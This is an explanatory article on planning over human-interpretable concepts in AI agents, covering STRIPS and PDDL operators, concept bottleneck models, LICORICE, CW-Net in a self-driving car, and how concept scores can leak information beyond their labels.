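# Planning over human-interpretable concepts in AI agents

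## States, concepts and plans

In artificial intelligence, planning is the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. A warehouse robot that works out its route before it moves is planning. Some planners describe the situations along the way by predicting exact coordinates or the pixels of the next camera image, while others use statements that a person can read and check, such as "the door is open" or "the robot has the key". Planning over human-interpretable concepts means searching among statements like these. It appeals to researchers because a few statements can stand in for a very large number of exact situations, and because people can follow a plan in words they already use. However, someone or something has to supply the statements, and a plan that is correct according to them may still be impossible to carry out.

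Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, give the usual formal definition. A planning problem consists of a set S of possible states, a start state s₀, a set of goal states, a rule for which actions are available in each state, and a successor function f, where f(a, s) is the state that results from taking action a in state s. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from s₀ to a goal state, with each action available in the state where it is taken. The definition doesn't specify what a state is made of, and that choice determines how large the search is and whether people can read the result.

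A raw state is the low-level description that an agent receives or stores, such as pixels, joint angles or exact coordinates. A concept is a property of a situation that a person can name and check, such as "holding the key". A predicate is a concept with slots for objects. For example, the predicate On can be applied to a block and a table, written On(block, table), or to a cup and a shelf, written On(cup, shelf), and each is true in some states and false in others. The list of concepts that are true in a raw state is its abstract state. Many raw states usually share one abstract state, and any saving in the search comes from this sharing.

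### The key-and-door example

In a simple example task, a wall with one door divides a grid of 10 by 10 cells. The agent starts on the same side as a key and has to reach a goal cell on the other side. Its four actions are steps up, down, left and right. It picks up the key by stepping onto the key's cell, and opens the door by stepping against it while holding the key. The task is a simplified version of DoorKey, a standard test in the MiniGrid collection of small grid worlds. Researchers still use DoorKey, for instance in *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026). In MiniGrid, the agent also faces in a direction and needs separate actions to pick things up and open them. This makes the task hard to learn by trial and error because, according to *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022), the pick-up action has an effect in only a few states, and the opening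 action in exactly one.

With a fixed layout, the raw state consists of the agent's cell, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open, which gives at most 100 × 2 × 2 = 400 raw states. The true number is lower because, if the agent cannot drop the key, the door cannot be open while the key is still on the floor. The same world can be described with three yes-or-no concepts (key held, door open, at goal), which give 2³ = 8 abstract states. The abstract state in which the agent has the key, the door is shut and the agent is not at the goal covers 99 raw states, one for every cell except the goal.

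Suppose the shortest raw plan takes 25 steps. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4²⁵ sequences, about 1.1 quadrillion. With three abstract actions, get-key, open-door and go-to-goal, there are only 3³ = 27 three-step sequences.

That comparison is rather misleading, because no sensible planner tries move sequences one at a time. Most sequences revisit the same places; for example, up then right ends in the same cell as right then up. Burch and Holte (2011) note in *Automatic Move Pruning in General Single-Player Games* that a depth-first search with no check for duplicates can take exponential time even on a small square grid. A search that records the states it has visited examines at most 400 here. The fair comparison is therefore 400 against 8, a factor of fifty, which is a negligible difference on a modern computer.

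The concepts reduce the number of states more when the layout varies. If the key can be in any of the 100 cells, the raw count rises to 40,000, and if the goal can move too, it rises to four million. There are still 8 abstract states, and the same three-step plan solves every layout in which the agent can reach the key, the door and the goal. The abstract plan does not include the agent's movements between cells, so a route to the key must be found separately. A common method is bilevel planning, which pairs an abstract search with a low-level one.

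### Operators

Each abstract action needs a rule for when it applies and what it changes. That rule is an operator. Here is open-door in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a notation that Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, drew up for a planning competition:

```
(:action open-door
   :parameters ()
   :precondition (and (key-held) (not (door-open)))
   :effect (door-open))
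```

The precondition of open-door lists what must be true or false beforehand, which is that the agent has the key and the door is shut. The effect lists what changes. If the abstract state before the action is {key held}, the state after it is {key held, door open}. The effect does not include "at goal", so "at goal" keeps its old value, false. If an operator makes the concepts in a set A true and those in a set D false, it turns the abstract state s into (s − D) ∪ A. For open-door, A contains "door open" and D is empty. An action for dropping the key would have "key held" in D.

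The other two operators are get-key, which requires that the agent does not yet have the key and makes "key held" true, and go-to-goal, which requires an open door and makes "at goal" true. Only get-key applies at the start, only open-door applies next, and only go-to-goal applies after that, so exactly one of the 27 sequences is a valid plan.

The number of abstract states is small only when there are few facts. A world with n true-or-false facts has up to 2ⁿ abstract states, so twenty facts allow more than a million. Predicates keep the rules short even when there are many states, because one operator with a slot for the door covers every door in a building. Planning still requires a good search method.

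### From Shakey to learned representations

Operators in this form go back to a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute, where researchers built Shakey between 1966 and 1972. Shakey was a cart with a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors that rolled between rooms pushing boxes. Fikes and Nilsson recall in *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993) that it got its name because the camera shook whenever the robot moved.

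Researchers wrote Shakey's concepts by hand. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints their table of predicates for doors, wall faces, rooms, objects and the robot. One entry gives a door's status as "open". Others give the robot's coordinates and the tilt of its camera in degrees, so the same store held both concepts and raw readings. The researchers also added a predicate for names, which let a person type "halldoor" instead of the system's label, "d1".

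STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), worked on this store by combining a theorem prover with a search that reasons back from the goal. The program first tries to prove the goal from the facts of the current state. If the proof fails, it looks for an operator whose effects would let the proof continue, and makes that operator's precondition a new subgoal. On the key-and-door grid, "at goal" cannot be proved at the start. Go-to-goal would make it true but requires an open door, open-door requires the key, and get-key can be applied immediately. The program would apply get-key and continue from the new state.

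Fikes and Nilsson gave STRIPS three tasks in a world of four rooms and a corridor. To send the robot to a spot in another room, STRIPS found a five-step plan in 123 seconds of computing, about 105 of them spent on proofs, without applying any operator that the plan did not use. To turn on a high light switch, it planned for the robot to go to a box, climb onto it, climb off, push it to the switch, climb on again, and turn on the light. Two of these six steps, the first climb onto the box and the climb off, were unnecessary. The plan satisfied every precondition in the model, but the real robot, Shakey, could not have executed it because it could neither climb boxes nor work switches.

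Even feasible actions often left the real world in a state that STRIPS had not predicted. The researchers therefore added a monitor that identified the facts the rest of the plan relied on and checked them after each step.

The convention that unmentioned facts stay as they were solved a practical problem that had held up earlier work. In *STRIPS*, the first write-up of the planner, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) discuss a system by their colleague Cordell Green that treated planning purely as theorem proving. Green had to supply an axiom for everything an action leaves unchanged, for example that objects stay put when the robot moves. Researchers call this the frame problem. On the grid, three operators and three concepts make nine pairs, of which only three involve a change, so Green's method would need axioms for the other six. A model with hundreds of facts would need far more. In 1993, Fikes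 and Nilsson called the convention arguably their key technical contribution, but admitted that their account of it was "vague and flawed" and that a satisfactory formal treatment came only years later. They also noted that the framework assumes that actions happen one at a time, that there are no delays, and that only the plan changes the world.

PDDL inherited the convention and gave researchers a common notation for comparing planners. Ghallab and colleagues meant it to express the "physics" of a domain, such as which actions are possible and what effects they have, without advising planners how to search. Variants are still in use, but someone still has to choose the predicates and write the operators.

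Neural networks offered a way to avoid that labour by learning their own representations from data. Some agents now plan by predicting latent states, which are vectors inside the network whose entries have no given meaning. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) observed that systems with learned representations often outperformed those with human-designed ones, but were opaque to people. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, describe a similar change among agents that operate websites. Older planners needed explicit models of the world and of each action, while agents built on large language models often plan implicitly, as black boxes, which makes it hard to find out why one failed.

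### Representing, searching and explaining

Kambhampati and colleagues separate two reasons for wanting symbols in an AI system: the system may need them for its own reasoning, or people may need them to communicate with it. In their view, the second reason holds even if the first does not. An agent's internal reasoning can use concepts to describe its situation without searching over them, so concepts have three possible roles in planning: representing the situation, searching for a plan, and explaining the choice.

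On the grid, a network might turn the camera image into the three truth values and pass them to a learned rule that picks the next subtask. This agent uses concepts to represent the situation but doesn't plan ahead. A planner that chains get-key, open-door and go-to-goal uses concepts for both representation and search. A third agent might find its 25 moves by searching raw states, after which a separate program reports that it went left first because the door needs a key. Here the concepts are used only for explanation, and the report could be clear but false. STRIPS used concepts for representation and search. Its plans are readable, but Fikes and Nilsson describe no component that could explain why it chose one plan over another.

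Some evidence suggests that people do better with explanations based on concepts than with those based on pixels. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes an experiment in which 50 people judged whether an image classifier relied on the object in a picture or on the caption beneath it. When shown maps of the important pixels, 52% answered correctly, which is close to chance, but nearly everyone did when given scores for the importance of each concept. The task suited concept scores because it asked about two things that have names. A plan with many steps is also harder to convey than one classification.

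### What "human-interpretable" requires

To be human-interpretable, a concept must have a name that people share, be something people can check, and belong to a list short enough to read. A symbol inside a machine may not meet these requirements. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that abstractions a system develops for its own efficiency may make no sense to people.

Using the same word for a concept does not guarantee a shared meaning. Under the definition in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), people must agree on which examples a symbol covers and which symbol fits a given example. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) propose a test of agreement in which any change that makes a thing seem more "open" to a person must also raise the model's score for "open". *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) defines interpretability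 relative to a particular observer's vocabulary, so a term that is plain to a railway signaller may be useless to a passenger.

Human checks matter more when concepts are named automatically. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system with more than 33,000 concepts, which a language model named. The paper warns that a language model can give a fluent, confident name to a statistical pattern that no person would recognise, and that a second language model may then rate the name as sensible. Even a concept that is clear to people can enter the plan with the wrong truth value. In a grid world, for example, anyone can see whether a door is open, but the agent's own detector for "door open" can be wrong.

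Barbiero and colleagues give the extreme case of a rule that nobody could take in because it has a thousand conditions, even though each is well defined. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) shows that people struggle with far fewer. Researchers split 125 people into four groups and asked three of the groups to mark which concepts, from a list of 8, 16 or 32, were present in photographs. With 8 concepts, participants found 71.7% of those present and took a median of 17.4 seconds per image. With 32, they found 56.8% and took 46.2 seconds. The researchers recommend using fewer than 32 concepts. Results varied widely between participants, and the task involved photographs rather than plans, so the downward trend is more informative than the exact limit.

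Any limit on the number of concepts has to apply to those a person must read at one time. A robot that handles 20 objects has 380 possible facts from the predicate On(x, y) alone, but a plan to clear one shelf may involve only five of them.

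## Making decisions pass through named concepts

When a neural network chooses actions directly from camera images, people can't read its reasons. One remedy is to split the network in two and pass only named concepts from the first half to the second, through a layer called a concept bottleneck. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the design and gave it its standard form for image classifiers, and other researchers have since built it into game-playing agents, robot teams and a self-driving car. The design is appealing because the decision depends only on the concepts, so a list of them should also be a list of the reasons. This fails when the numbers in the layer don't measure the concepts they are named after, which happens quite often.

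### From input to scores to decision

The half of the network before the bottleneck, g, takes a raw state x and produces a score for each concept, usually a probability between 0 and 1. The half after it, f, receives those scores and nothing else, so the decision is

ŷ = f(g(x)).

On the key-and-door grid, x might be a camera image taken just after the agent picks up the key. For this image, g might give 0.97 for "key held", 0.08 for "door open" and 0.02 for "at goal", and f would use these scores to choose a subtask, in this case opening the door. A person who disagrees with the choice can check whether the fault lies in the scores or in how f used them.

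Koh and colleagues used the design to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee x-ray examples and to identify species in 11,788 bird photographs. For the birds, g was a large image network and f was a single linear layer, so the score for each species was a weighted sum of the scores for 112 concepts, which were visual attributes such as belly colour.

To train both halves, researchers need examples that come with the right decision and also with the right value of every concept. The usual loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is a sum:

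L = L_task + λ · L_concept

L_task measures how bad the decisions are, L_concept measures how far the scores are from the true concept values, and λ sets how heavily concept errors count. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the right answer, so the penalty is near zero when the network is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong.

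Joint training minimises this sum over g and f at once. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) defines sequential training as first fitting g to the concept labels and then fitting f to the scores that g produces. Errors in the decisions therefore can no longer change the scores. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values. According to *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari et al., 2022), an f trained this way receives estimated probabilities only when the finished model is in use.

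The choice of training method made little difference to concept accuracy. On the birds, Koh and colleagues measured a concept error of 3.1% after joint training and 3.4% after sequential or independent training. On the x-rays, joint training was slightly worse, with an error of 0.543 against 0.527 for sequential training. The choice matters more for what information the scores carry besides the concepts, which these figures do not measure.

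Because f takes only the scores as input, a person can correct a mistaken score while the system is running. If g gives "door open" a score of 0.08 when the door is open, the person can change it to 1, and f computes a new decision without retraining. Researchers call this an intervention. Interventions can have unpredictable results, which *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists among the five main limitations of models trained on concept labels.

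### Training an agent with a few hundred labels

A classifier's training set is fixed, so people can label it once. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards, keeps producing new states and can visit millions of them in one training run. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, set out to train such agents with a few hundred or a few thousand concept labels. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is π(s) = f(g(s)), where s is the state. Earlier concept agents used the loss given above, with a reinforcement-learning loss in place of L_task, and needed a label for every state.

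LICORICE works in rounds. The agent plays with its current policy, and the program keeps a random selection of the states it visits, because neighbouring states are nearly identical and labelling them all would be wasteful. Several copies of the concept predictor then predict the concepts in the selected states, and the program requests labels for the states where the predictions differ most. For a concept with separate categories, disagreement is 1 minus the share of copies that make the most common prediction. If three of five copies predict that the door is open and two that it is shut, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The program then trains g on all the labels so far, freezes it, and trains f by trial and error. Labelling is spread over the rounds because an untrained agent rarely gets through the door and so supplies few pictures of what lies beyond it.

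Ye and colleagues tested LICORICE on five simple games with image input. One was DoorKey, the MiniGrid task that the key-and-door example is based on, which they described with 12 concepts. With 300 labels, LICORICE reached 99% of the reward earned by an agent that received the true concepts. A method with no limit on labels did about as well but used 4 million. Across the five games, LICORICE used between 300 and 5,000 labels and the unlimited method used between 1 million and 15 million, and both came close to the maximum reward in every game. The savings came from different steps in different games. In DoorKey, reward fell to 78% without the random selection and to 82% without the choice by disagreement. With one round instead of several, reward stayed at 99%, but the concept error rose from 5% to 9%.

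A high reward is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are right. The earlier labels came from DoorKey's source code and had no noise, so the researchers also tried labelling with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can read images. GPT-4o got 30% of the DoorKey concepts wrong, and the agent trained on its labels got 31% wrong, yet that agent still earned 83% of the maximum reward. In three of the other games, agents trained on GPT-4o's labels earned less than 25%. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these low figures are a poor guide to what automatic labelling can do now. But the DoorKey result still shows that an agent can do fairly well while nearly a third of the concepts it displays are false.

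To test correction by hand, Ye and colleagues corrupted the concept scores, for instance by randomly changing each discrete concept with probability 0.2. They then restored the true values one concept at a time, starting with the most useful, and the reward rose as they did so. In two DoorKey examples, correcting the door's status alone changed the agent's action. Random corruption is an easy test, though, because the errors in different concepts are independent, whereas a real perception system tends to get several concepts wrong together.

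### When correcting some concepts makes things worse

In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues developed the unlimited-label method for teams of robots that play tag. Attackers try to reach a goal while defenders try to stop them, and a robot can remove an opponent by facing it and tagging it at close range. The researchers trained only the defenders. Each defender's decisions passed through five kinds of concept: whether an opponent is in range, which strategy the attackers are following (left, right or random), which attacker to target, and the relative orientation and position of each opponent.

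In simulated games with two robots on each side, the defenders won 83% of the time with the concept-based network, compared with 19% with a network without concepts. Forcing the range concept to "in range" made the defenders try to tag much more often, and forcing the strategy concept to "left" or "right" made the whole team move to that side.

The researchers then ran the same policies on four real robots, which moved differently from the simulated ones. The win rate fell to 25%. The network without concepts did better at first, with 35%, because it had settled into driving in circles and tagging constantly, which works about equally well anywhere. But with a program supplying the true values of all five concepts at every step, the concept policy won 95% of its games. Partial correction gave a much less orderly picture:

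| Concepts corrected | Win rate in simulation | Win rate on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Range, strategy, target | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Range, target, orientation, position | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Orientation, position | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| All five | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Two of the partial corrections in simulation, and one on the real robots, did worse than no correction. The one on the real robots had a win rate of 0.20, against 0.25 with no correction. Also on the real robots, adding true values for range and target to those for orientation and position lowered the win rate from 0.80 to 0.60. These differences are small for the number of games. The researchers played 20 games on the real robots, so the first difference is one game and the second is four. The results suggest that correcting more concepts can lower the win rate, but the evidence that correcting everything helps is much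 stronger, since it raised the number of wins from 5 to 19.

There are still good reasons to expect the pattern. Zabounidis and colleagues found that correcting range and target but not strategy increased the errors in the predicted strategy. The key-and-door grid shows a more general cause. Suppose the agent has the key and has opened the door, but g outputs "no key, door shut". A helper who corrects only the door produces "no key, door open". If the agent cannot drop the key, that combination never occurs in the game, so f was not trained on it and may output anything. Correcting one of two matching errors can therefore do more harm than leaving both. To correct an agent safely, a person should know which concepts belong together and correct them as a group.

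### CW-Net: a bottleneck in a self-driving car

Researchers at MIT and the autonomous-driving company Motional put a concept bottleneck into a full-size robotaxi. They named the system CW-Net, for Concept-Wrapper Network, because it wraps around an existing planner. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes it. The paper was first released as a preprint, and *Nature* published it in September 2026.

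For each decision, a separate program generates 146 candidate trajectories for the car. The planner's existing network encodes each candidate, together with the surrounding scene, as a latent vector zᵢ. In the original planner, a final layer computed a reward directly from each vector, and the car followed the candidate with the highest reward. CW-Net replaces that layer with a classifier g and a new reward layer h. The classifier turns each vector into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", and h computes the reward from those scores alone. The car then follows the candidate i with the largest value of h(g(zᵢ)). Suppose the trajectory that continues driving scores 0.9 for "approaching stopped vehicle" and the one that brakes scores 0.2. If the reward layer penalises that concept, the car brakes. The two sets of scores can also be used to build a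 contrastive explanation, which explains why the planner chose one trajectory over the other.

The loss again has two parts, one that makes the classifier match the concept labels and one that makes the wrapped planner match the original planner's choices. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training set contained 130 million labelled scenes. Kenny and colleagues found that the wrapper changed driving performance by less than 1%. Because they had trained it to imitate the original planner, this small difference means that the car kept the planner's faults along with its skills, which suits a tool for finding faults.

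STRIPS searches for plans in terms of concepts, but CW-Net only ranks paths that another program has already finished. It has no operators and no world model with concepts in it, and if all 146 paths are poor, the best-scoring one will be poor too. Its concepts represent the situation and explain the choice. The concepts in LICORICE and in the tag-playing robots do the same, and the policies in those systems pick the next action without looking ahead.

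### Three incidents and the online studies

Kenny and colleagues report three incidents in which the concept display was relevant to something puzzling that the car did. In one, which involved parked cars, the team was using a parallel version of CW-Net, whose classifier ran beside the original planner. Its concepts described the situation after the fact and had no part in the decision, unlike the concepts in the main version, which have a direct role.

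In another incident, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. Tomov (2026), one of the paper's senior authors, writes in the company account *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its past training data, and that this planner was an earlier experimental version with notable gaps.

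In the most instructive case, the car repeatedly stopped for a cyclist, and the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the score for "close to cyclist" was low, which made the driver more cautious. Later analysis, described in The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, found that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had set up the experimental planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner was choosing trajectories that would have led to a collision, and a backup braking system was overriding them.

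The driver learned something true and useful from the low score, but the score could not explain the stop, because the backup brakes, which are not part of CW-Net, caused it. Tomov writes of the system, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it." That was false of the car in the cyclist incident, and the concepts triggered nothing in the parked-cars incident. The claim can be true only of the planner's own choice of trajectory in the main version of CW-Net.

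The team also tested whether the concepts help people predict what a car will do. The preprint described an online study of 120 people. For the *Nature* version, The Rundown reports two online studies. One involved nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. The other compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, and analysed 99 participants after attention checks. The concepts improved people's predictions, including predictions of surprising events in the 99-person study. The material was recorded on real roads in Las Vegas with a person driving, and predicting a recorded drive from a desk is easier than taking over a moving vehicle in time. The researchers say that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and they have tested only one type of planner in a limited set of scenarios. It is still unknown whether such a display prevents crashes.

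### What a score means when its label is often wrong

In MIT News, Kenny describes CW-Net as "causally faithful", which he says provides some guarantees about the explanations. A faithful explanation names what caused the decision. In the main version, the scores are the only input to the reward layer, so they certainly cause the choice of trajectory, but it is much less certain that the names accurately describe the scores.

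The preprint reports a concept F1 of only 0.31. F1 combines precision P, the share of a detector's positive calls that are correct, with recall R, the share of true cases that the detector finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A concept detector with an F1 of 0.31 might have precision and recall of 31% each, or it might find 69% of the true cases but be right in only 20% of its positive calls. In both cases, most of the detector's positive calls are wrong.

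F1 can be low for rare events even when a detector is usually right, which may explain some of the low figure. Suppose cyclists are close in 100 of 100,000 scenes. A detector that finds 90 of them and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other scenes is right about 99% of the time, but its F1 is only 0.15 because its 999 false alarms far outnumber its 90 hits. F1 also varies between concepts, so knowing how reliable each concept is would help a driver more than one figure for all of them.

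Still, when "approaching stopped vehicle" scores 0.9 on an empty road, the planner may be treating the scene exactly as it would treat one with a stopped vehicle. The explanation is then faithful to the planner's reasoning, even though there is no vehicle. That is how Tomov interprets the incident with the cone. Alternatively, the score may respond to something else, perhaps the layout of that stretch of track, and "approaching stopped vehicle" is merely the nearest available label. The score would still have caused the braking, but the label would misstate the reason. The display looks the same in both cases. Removing the cone showed that the cone was not the cause, but it did not separate these two possibilities. An engineer could do that by placing real stopped vehicles in various spots, recreating the layout elsewhere without one, and checking whether the score follows the vehicles or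 the layout.

It is odd that CW-Net's planner drives within 1% of the original when the concepts it relies on are so often wrong and it has no other input. This may be because many of the 146 candidates are nearly as good as one another. But we would also expect this result if the concept scores carried useful information that their names don't describe.

### Leakage

Researchers call this leakage, meaning that a concept's numerical score carries information beyond what the concept's name describes. In the grid, suppose that the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right of the far room, and that the agent must pick a side as it goes through the open door. None of the three concepts covers which side the goal is on. If g always gives "door open" a score of 0.95, f can only guess, and its average task loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If g instead gives 0.95 when the goal is on the left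 and 0.85 when it is on the right, f can learn to go left only when the score is above 0.9, and it will always choose correctly.

| Score for "door open" | Concept loss | Task loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 if the goal is left, 0.85 if right | 0.11 | about 0 |

The second scheme is slightly worse on the concept and much better on the task, so joint training on the combined loss will favour it unless λ is above about 12. Even a λ that high would not help for long, because scores of 0.95 and 0.94 would distinguish the two sides just as well with about a tenth of the extra concept loss. Someone who sees "door open: 85%" on the display will read it as slight doubt about the door.

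*CBM-Bench* (2026), a guide to evaluating concept bottlenecks, gives a formula for the amount of leakage from a concept to the decision:

CTL = max(0, I(c, y)/H(y) − I(c\*, y)/H(y))

Here y is the right decision, c is the predicted score, and c\* is the true value of the concept. H(y) is the uncertainty about the decision in bits, and I is how many of those bits are removed by knowing the score or the true value. In the example, H(y) is 1 bit. The door is open either way, so knowing the true value removes none of the uncertainty. Knowing the leaky score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this task leakage and distinguishes it from inter-concept leakage, in which the score for one concept carries information about another. For example, the score for "door open" might also indicate whether the agent has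 the key.

Sequential training doesn't push g to encode extra information in the scores, because g is finished before f starts learning. The scores can still carry such information, though. If the light is poorer on the right of the room, the door detector may be a little less certain there, and f can learn to use the difference. Joint training looks worse. The 2025 survey cites experiments in which it caused significant leakage even though the researchers had removed the correlations between concepts.

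### How much real systems leak

Soon after the original paper, Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced each concept score in Koh's two tasks. They found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images, so a score named after one part of a bird could depend on other parts of the picture.

The formula gives leakage scores well below the maximum for image classifiers, but the scores vary with the design. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found an average of 0.052 for a plain concept bottleneck, 0.098 for a version that represents each concept as a vector, and 0.108 for one that treats concepts as probability distributions. Each average comes from a single training run. A fourth design scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its decisions bypass the bottleneck.

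*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two tests for leakage that don't require information theory. The first shuffles the concepts so that they lose their meaning. A model that relies on that meaning should then do no better than chance, which is 10% with ten classes, so any accuracy above chance is leakage. The second replaces the model's own concept values with the true ones. This should improve accuracy or leave it unchanged, so if accuracy drops, the model was using something other than the concepts. A popular design whose concept scores can take any value leaked strongly. The second test also shows a risk of correcting concepts by hand, because entering the right value in a leaky model erases the extra information the model was using.

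In November 2026, *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reported a causal test of CW-Net's architecture. Julie Shah, a senior author of the original CW-Net paper, also co-wrote this one. In one task, a simulated aircraft follows another. Four concepts in two opposed pairs describe it: lead or lag pursuit (aiming ahead of the other aircraft or behind it), and climb or dive. The researchers compared similar situations that differed in only one pair. For example, the aircraft might change from lead to lag pursuit while climbing in both cases. "Dive" is absent both times, so if a change in the "dive" score moves the controls, the reason has nothing to do with diving. The researchers measured the influence of each concept whose label stayed the same, then calculated how much of that influence came from concepts that were present.

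In CW-Net, the concepts that were present accounted for 50% of the influence. Two of the four concepts are present at any time, so spreading the influence evenly over all four, regardless of their names, would also give 50%. In a car-racing game where one of three concepts is present at a time, the share was 33%, which also matches an even spread. Yet CW-Net had identified the concepts correctly between 90% and 98% of the time. For a concept bottleneck of Koh's type on the bird photographs, the team used a simpler test in which they switched off one concept at a time and recorded how much the output changed. Concepts absent from the bird accounted for 58% of the change, even though the model's concept accuracy was 97.7%.

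Rountree and colleagues did not test the Motional car, and they were comparing CW-Net with their own replacement for it. But their results undermine the argument that a bottleneck is faithful simply because everything passes through it. In these tasks, CW-Net's concepts were far more accurate than the car's, yet their names still gave almost no indication of which scores were moving the controls.

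### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this design as a hard concept bottleneck. In the grid example, 0.95 and 0.85 both become 1, which removes the hidden message. A network can then pass on extra information only by getting a concept wrong, and people can detect that by checking the concepts. But the agent has to guess again, and it goes to the wrong side of the room half the time. Rounding also discards uncertainty. Door detector scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both reach f as 1, although a cautious agent should treat them differently.

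A separate residual channel can carry the information that the named concepts leave out, so that the concept scores need not encode it in hidden ways. Zabounidis and colleagues added one to some of their tag-playing robots and used a procedure called whitening to remove correlations between the residual and the concepts. (They call these models "soft", a word that other papers use for concept scores that are not rounded.) Whitening removes only linear correlations, and they applied it only partially because thorough whitening made training unstable. A larger problem is that nobody can read or correct the residual. On the real robots, the residual version won 2 of 20 games, and it won none when its named concepts were corrected. Those concepts did not include orientation and position, which mattered most on the real robots, so the helper could not correct the most important errors.

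Rountree and colleagues changed both the architecture and the loss. In their system, CCW-Net, each concept is a vector whose length indicates whether the concept is present and whose direction indicates how. An absent concept's vector has length close to zero, so it contributes almost nothing to the decision. Additional loss terms penalise any influence from absent concepts and require the present concepts' contributions to add up to the right output. Present concepts accounted for 94.5% of the influence in the aircraft task and 89.8% in the racing game. Without the extra loss terms, the figures were still 88.1% and 87.5%, so most of the effect came from the architecture.

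In the racing game, CCW-Net's actions were less accurate than CW-Net's, with a mean squared error of 0.042 against 0.0015, although both cars got round the track. For the aircraft, each concept was a vector of 16 numbers, and "climb" is a name for all 16 together. The vector's direction can carry a lot of information that the word "climb" does not. This is leakage by the usual definition, even if the information comes from a concept that is present. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* makes a similar criticism of earlier designs that used vectors. Also, if absent concepts have no effect on the decision, "no key" cannot be a reason for fetching the key unless someone adds it as a separate concept.

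CCW-Net was also sensitive to wrong labels. Making 10% of the concept labels wrong cut the share of influence from present concepts from 97.3% to 71.6% in the aircraft task, but hardly changed concept accuracy. Leaving 90% of the data without concept labels reduced the share only to 93.3%. This suggests that a few hundred careful labels, of the kind LICORICE uses, may be more useful than millions of doubtful ones, and that a labeller with an error rate like GPT-4o's in DoorKey could do damage that the usual accuracy figures would not show.

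When scores leak because the list of concepts is incomplete, the most readable fix is to add the missing concepts. A fourth concept, "goal on the left", would let the grid agent choose the correct side even with every score rounded. In the simulated tag game with two robots on each side, a policy restricted to range, strategy and target won 23% of its games. A residual channel raised that to 51%, with large differences between training runs. With orientation and position added as named concepts and no residual channel, the defenders won 83%.

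## What a set of concepts must preserve

The theory of state abstraction, which researchers developed to shrink large planning problems, offers a way to work out which concepts are missing. It treats a set of concepts as a function φ that maps each raw state s to an abstract state φ(s). If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), the concepts merge the two raw states, and an agent that sees only the concepts has to act the same way in both. This is harmless if the same action is right in both states. Otherwise, the effect can range from a slightly slower route to never reaching the goal.

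### Action values

Most of the theory uses the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP extends the planning problem defined earlier by allowing an action to lead to several next states, each with a fixed probability, and by giving a reward for every action. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 two steps from now is worth γ².

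The optimal action value Q\*(s, a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards:

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (average over next states s′ of the highest Q\*(s′, a′))

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward. In the key-and-door grid, suppose the actions are the three subtasks, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. Once the door is open, go-to-goal is worth 1. With the key in hand and the door shut, open-door is worth 0.9, and at the start, get-key is worth 0.81. Trying to open the door without the key wastes a turn, so at the start it is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73.

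Whether a set of concepts is good enough depends on the actions as well as the states. The grid's three concepts are inadequate when the actions are up, down, left and right, because they merge 99 cells from which the agent needs to move in different directions. With subtasks as actions, open-door is the right choice in all 99. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) gives the example of walking. "Advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is planted and the left leg when the right is planted. A method that merges states but keeps the original commands does not capture what the two situations have in common.

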